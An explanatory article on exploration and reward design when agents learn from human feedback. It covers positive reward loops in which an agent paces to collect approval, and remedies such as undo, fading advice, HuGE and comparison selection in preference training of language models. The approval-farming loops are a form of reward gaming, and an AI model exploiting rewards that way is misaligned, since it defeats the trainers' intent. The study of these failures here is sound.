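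According to CogSci Summaries' account of the robot experiments, the undo response made trainers feel that the robot was no longer ignoring their negative rewards, and the robot learned faster.

Undo can also break a positive circuit, depending on whether the agent counts praise for the move back. Suppose the corridor agent steps left from cell 4, receives -0.5, and is returned to cell 4 by the undo. If it receives no reward for the move back, the round trip loses 0.5, so pacing is a net loss at any discount factor. If the trainer praises the move back with +1 and the agent counts it, the round trip still gains 0.5, and the undo carries out half of the loop. A designer should therefore make the agent ignore praise for the move back.

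Undo also has no effect on a loop that the trainer never criticises, such as pacing in front of someone who praises any movement along the path. Some actions cannot be reversed, such as a robot pushing a cup off a table.

### Making untried actions attractive

In the jumping example, the myopic agent settled for a step worth +0.3 because its estimate for the untried jump was 0. If all estimates instead start at 1, the highest signal the trainer gives, and the step size is 0.2, the first +0.3 lowers the estimate for stepping to 0.86. The jump still has an estimate of 1, so the agent tries it next and discovers that it earns +1.

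Such optimistic starting values make the agent try every action, including ones that are obviously wrong to the trainer. If the best available action earns +0.3 and a bad one earns -1, the agent has to take the bad action twice, lowering its estimate from 1 to 0.6 and then to 0.28, before it is sure to prefer the good one. Knox and Stone's grid has 30 cells with four moves each, so trying every move once would take about 120 of the 300 steps in a session, even if the robot never had to repeat a move to get from one cell to another.

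Many of these moves would contradict feedback the trainer had already given, so Knox and Stone expected the trainer to become confused. The agent would seem unable to learn, and live training would lose the quick progress that makes it appealing. Knox and Stone suggest mild optimism, or starting at an estimate of the average reward, but left testing to later work. With an average of 0.65 in the jumping example, one approval would lower the estimate for stepping to 0.58, and the agent would then try the jump. The agent would still stop searching once it found an action that earned more than the average, even if a better one existed.

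Novelty bonuses similarly give the agent extra reward for reaching states it has rarely or never visited, and the bonus shrinks with repeated visits. This draws the agent out of familiar places without a trainer's help. But Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023) point out in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* that an agent rewarded only for reaching new states wastes effort on places irrelevant to the task. The waste grows with the size of the environment.

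Neither method removes a positive circuit. Both help the agent learn each action's value, but in the episodic corridor at γ = 0.99, pacing has a higher true value than finishing. A novelty bonus might send the agent through the goal a few times, but the loop would still earn 0.5 per round trip after the bonus faded.

### Letting the advice fade

Policy-invariant explicit shaping, or PIES, combines a programmed reward with advice that fades over time. It keeps one set of action values, Q, for the programmed reward and another, Φ, for the advice. The agent chooses

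a = argmaxₐ [Q(s, a) + ξΦ(s, a)]

and the weight ξ falls from 1 to 0 on a fixed schedule. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* presents the separate value function as an advantage, because the agent can consider the long-term consequences of following the advice. This speeds up learning most at the beginning.

If the agent adds up future advice, positive circuits can also return while the weight on advice is high. Suppose the corridor gives a programmed reward of 1 at the goal, the trainer's signals serve as advice, and γ is 0.9. In cell 4, the best return from the programmed reward is 1 for going right and 0.81 for going left first. The best return from the advice is 1 for going right and 2.1 for going left, because the agent can pace and collect approval forever. An agent using both sets of values would pace until the weight ξ dropped below about 0.17. If ξ fell evenly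 over 100 episodes, the agent would stop pacing in episode 83.

After that, the agent would finish every time, so PIES does remedy bad advice, but only after a wait. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) criticises the fixed schedule because the agent may waste computation and experience on bad advice and may not make enough use of good advice. A designer who doesn't know how good the trainer is can't avoid both problems by choosing one schedule in advance.

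PIES also needs the programmed reward, because the optimal policy it guarantees is defined by that reward. If approval is the only reward, fading it out leaves the agent with nothing to learn from.

### Exploring while someone is watching

*Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2018) describes a method that makes exploration depend on whether someone is watching, because an absent trainer can't correct a risky experiment. The method extends the Advise rule, which treats feedback as votes for or against an action.

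While the trainer is watching, the robot has a 50% chance of favouring an action the trainer has not yet seen in the current state. Otherwise, it favours actions with more approval than disapproval. When nobody is watching, it uses only approved actions. If no suitable action exists, it goes back to the ordinary rule.

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot pushing a cup to a target on the edge of a table, which was divided into a 6-by-8 grid. The robot earned 100 points for reaching the target, lost 125 if the cup fell off, and lost 1 for any other position. A simulated trainer praised moves towards the target and criticised moves away from it, commenting on 90% of the moves it watched. The researchers added up the reward over each run of 100 episodes.

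| Episodes with a trainer watching | Ordinary rule | Attention-dependent exploration | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 4,878 | 7,024 | 44% |
| 50 of 100 | 5,441 | 6,854 | 26% |
| 100 of 100 | 6,446 | 6,832 | 6% |

The method helps most when the trainer is away for long periods. It earned slightly more reward with 20 watched episodes than with 100, probably because trying new actions reduces reward and a robot under constant observation never stops trying them. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues acknowledge that the ordinary rule could also match the method under full attention if it explored more aggressively.

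The result with real people is much weaker. Fourteen people supervised a physical robot, and the analysis included ten of them. Over the 20 laboratory episodes, the difference between the methods was far from significant (p = 0.787). Kessler Faulkner and colleagues then continued each robot's learning in simulation, where the new method scored higher (11,491 against 10,103), but not significantly (p = 0.085).

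Relying on approved actions would stop the corridor agent from pacing when it is alone, because the trainer approves only of steps to the right. If the trainer praised any movement along the path, both directions would be approved and the method would not prevent pacing. The method also narrows exploration further whenever nobody is watching, because it limits the agent to approved actions. In the experiments, the robot was told when someone was watching, but a household robot would have to work that out from its sensors.

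### Letting feedback choose only where to explore

Another way to stop approval from creating loops is to keep it out of the objective. Torne and colleagues observe that a reward function both defines the goal and guides the agent's search for it. Their method, Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), uses human feedback only to guide the search.

In HuGE, a person compares two states the agent has visited and picks the one closer to the goal. From many such comparisons, HuGE learns to estimate each state's distance f from the goal. It then chooses a visited state to explore from, with probability proportional to exp(−αf). The agent travels there using its current policy and then moves randomly.

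Suppose the corridor agent has visited cells 1, 2 and 3, with estimated distances of 4, 3 and 2. At α = 1, it starts from cell 1 in 9% of its attempts, cell 2 in 24% and cell 3 in 67%. At α = 0, it chooses all three equally often. A higher α therefore makes the agent trust the people who made the comparisons more. If they had the order backwards, the agent at α = 1 would still start from cell 3 in 9% of its attempts, so their mistake would slow it down without blocking the route.

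The policy learns from the recorded trips through *hindsight relabelling*. If a trip ended in cell 3, the agent treats it as an example of how to reach cell 3, even if it was trying to reach cell 5. This training uses no human reward, so the agent can't earn approval by pacing.

Torne and colleagues tested HuGE on six simulated tasks, including stacking blocks and working in a kitchen, with computer-generated comparisons. HuGE eventually did as well as a version that always chose the best place to explore from, and better than a method that used the same kind of comparisons to learn a reward and then maximised it. In one illustration, noisy feedback produced a learned reward with three peaks. A policy that maximised this reward could get stuck on the wrong peak, but HuGE learned to reach all three, including the goal. A misleading reward peak is a different problem from a positive circuit,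 and the experiments didn't test repeating loops of approval.

For the kitchen task, 109 people from 13 countries gave 2,678 comparisons through a website. Giving the suggested 30 comparisons took less than two minutes on average. The robot did better with these than with comparisons a computer generated from a simple formula, perhaps because people used information that the formula left out. A physical robot given a head start of five demonstrations learned a pick-and-place task from about 130 comparisons over 20 hours of training, or roughly one every nine minutes.

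Asking fewer questions slows learning. When Torne and colleagues varied the interval between rounds of questions from 1 to 500 episodes, learning took fewer comparisons but more steps at longer intervals. Asking rarely makes sense in a simulator, where steps are quick to run, but on a physical robot, more frequent questions may save more time than they take. HuGE also requires a goal that the agent can recognise as a state, so it suits stacking blocks better than patrolling a room or writing a pleasant answer.

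*CueLearner* also keeps human feedback out of the reward. The trainer suggests how to improve an action, for example "more to the left", and a neural network learns to predict these corrections. The network adjusts the agent's actions in every second training episode and stops after a set number of episodes. The agent learns from a programmed reward throughout, and in the unguided episodes it can try actions that the corrections would have changed.

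In simulated billiards, 500 to 1,000 corrections reduced the number of training steps by about a third. Achieving the same gain with approval and disapproval took five times as many labels. In a navigation task where the unguided agent made no real progress, 350 to 500 corrections were enough, as were 50 to 100 demonstrations. Programs supplied the labels in these comparisons, and the one for billiards was an agent that had already learned the game. A person who can't see how to improve a shot could not give equally good corrections.

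Recent work on language models uses a similar separation. In *FBOS-RL* (2026), a model answers a question, receives feedback on the answer, and tries again with both in its prompt. A fixed program checks each new answer and gives the reward, so bad feedback can waste an attempt without earning a reward for a wrong answer. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how much such feedback can widen a search. Written critiques raised the share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts from 0% to 27.6%. Showing the model its other attempts raised it to 18.8%, and doing both raised it to 30.4%. Another language model wrote the critiques, so the result doesn't show how useful ordinary users' comments would be.

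### Asking about the actions in doubt

Trainers often comment on actions the agent has already learned to evaluate. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent choose which of its actions to ask about. After each episode, it estimates the probability that each action was the best one available. It then asks about the actions with the highest uncertainty.

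With N possible actions, they first rescale the probability:

p′ = p / (p + (1 − p) / (N − 1))

and then calculate the entropy of p′ in bits. With four directions and no information, p is 0.25 and p′ is 0.5, which gives the maximum of 1 bit. After one approval from a trainer who is right 80% of the time, p is 0.57, p′ is 0.8 and the entropy drops to 0.72. One disapproval has the same effect on the entropy, with p′ at 0.2. The agent therefore tends to ask next about an action that nobody has judged.

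Erskine and colleagues used four simulated trainers who were right 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time, and the agent estimated their reliability as it learned. In the table, a higher score in the games means faster learning. The last row gives the percentage of time during training that a simulated adult with diabetes spent in the target blood-sugar range.

| Task | No feedback | Feedback on random actions | Feedback on uncertain actions |
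|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 201.3 | 209.2 | 209.8 |
| Pac-Man | 546.9 | 632.0 | 660.8 |
| Frozen lake, many routes | 0.0 | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| Frozen lake, most restricted | 0.0 | 19.1 | 26.4 |
| Blood sugar, adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from having feedback at all. Choosing which questions to ask adds little in Taxi, where many routes work. There, the agent may be uncertain because several actions are equally good, in which case an answer doesn't help much. In the restricted lake, every successful route passes through a few narrow gaps, so asking about the right action matters more.

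The agent can only request feedback on actions it has taken. If it has narrowed its behaviour to stepping, it won't request feedback on the jump, however uncertain its value is. Active queries therefore save the trainer's time, but the agent still needs another source of exploration. Erskine and colleagues also used small tasks in which the agent could keep a table of values, and they plan to test the method with real people.

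### When the best answer never enters the comparison

The same difficulty arises in training language models on preferences, when the model selects which two answers a person should compare. One approach, called optimism, favours answers whose value is still uncertain and might be very high. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that earlier optimistic methods can spend an extremely long time on the wrong comparisons.

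In one example, a model has three possible answers, one worth 1 and two worth 0. The method VPO measures uncertainty relative to a fixed reference, which in the simplest case is the best answer. The two bad answers are uncertain compared with the good one, so VPO makes them more likely. It then draws both answers for the next comparison from the same policy, and these are usually the two bad ones. The person's choice between them gives no information about the good answer, so the uncertainty remains and the model keeps favoring the bad answers.

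The first comparison has a 4/9 chance of containing only bad answers. If it does, the good answer may stay out of every comparison for up to exp(r_max/κ)/2 rounds, where r_max is the highest reward the method considers possible and κ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model. During those rounds, the model remains at least 0.5 below the best possible score. The total probability of this failure is at least 4/(9e), or about 16%.

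Li and Yan report a κ of 0.01 to 0.02 for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on preferences. With κ = 0.02 and r_max = 1, the limit would be about 2.6 × 10²¹ rounds. This is a worst case for a specially constructed problem, but it shows that a reward for uncertainty doesn't guarantee useful exploration.

Some methods instead compare each new answer with one from the original model. Li and Yan show that this can also fail. If the original model nearly always gives a terrible answer, a good answer and an excellent one will both beat it almost every time, so the comparisons give very little information about which of the two is better.

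Their solution is to compare an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and to update the reference in every round, so the answers used for comparison improve as the model does. For a small κ, the proven limit on the total shortfall grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. After a hundred times as many rounds, the limit on the average shortfall per round is about ten times smaller.

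The proof covers a fixed list of answers to a single question, and the limit includes the square of the number of answers. With 1,000 possible answers, that factor is a million, and a language model can write far more than 1,000 different texts. The comparison rule may still be useful in practice, but this guarantee doesn't establish how many human judgments a chatbot would need.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) tests online preference learning on actual language model responses. The model writes two responses to each prompt, a simulated person chooses one, and the model can update its policy after every 64 prompts. The final score is how often the simulated person would prefer the trained model's responses to the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts. Because the same simulated person provides both the feedback and the final score, the score can show faster learning of that person's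 preferences, but it can't reveal a habit that the simulated person likes and real users don't.

### Speed, effort and evidence

Changing the objective is the remedy for loops with the most direct experimental support. The designs in this table mostly address exploration, and their tests mostly measured learning speed.

| Design | Trap it addresses | Effect on learning speed | Demand on the trainer | Tested against loops? |
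|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low discount factor | Positive circuits | Quick in small tasks; all ten grid robots succeeded at γ = 0 | Feedback for every kind of situation | Yes, with live trainers |
| Continuing task | Positive circuits | Quick with full planning; much slower with local planning | Praise spread along the whole route | Yes, with live trainers |
| Undo after disapproval | Loops that contain a criticised step | Faster | Criticism soon after a mistake | No, speed and trainers' impressions |
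| Optimistic starting values | Narrowing | Probably slower at first | Patience with many wrong moves | No, and Knox and Stone left speed untested too |
| Novelty bonus | Narrowing | Slower than guided exploration in HuGE's comparison | None | No, speed only |
| Fading advice (PIES) | Lasting harm from bad advice | Faster with good advice, delayed by bad advice | Advice early on, plus a programmed reward | No, misleading advice and speed |
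| Attention-dependent exploration | Narrowing while watched | 6 to 44% more reward in simulation; no clear gain with ten people | Part-time supervision | No, reward during learning only |
| HuGE | Narrowing and false peaks in a learned reward | Faster than the alternatives; slower with fewer questions | About 130 to 2,700 simple comparisons | No, false peaks and speed |
| CueLearner | Narrowing when reward is rare | About a third fewer steps in billiards | 350 to 1,000 corrections | No, speed only |
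| Active queries | Uncertainty about actions already tried | Small gain over random questions in open tasks, larger in restricted ones | Answers to selected questions | No, speed only |
| Comparing successive policies | Good answers that never enter a comparison | Avoids an exponentially long delay in theory | One comparison per round | No, a proof about exploration |
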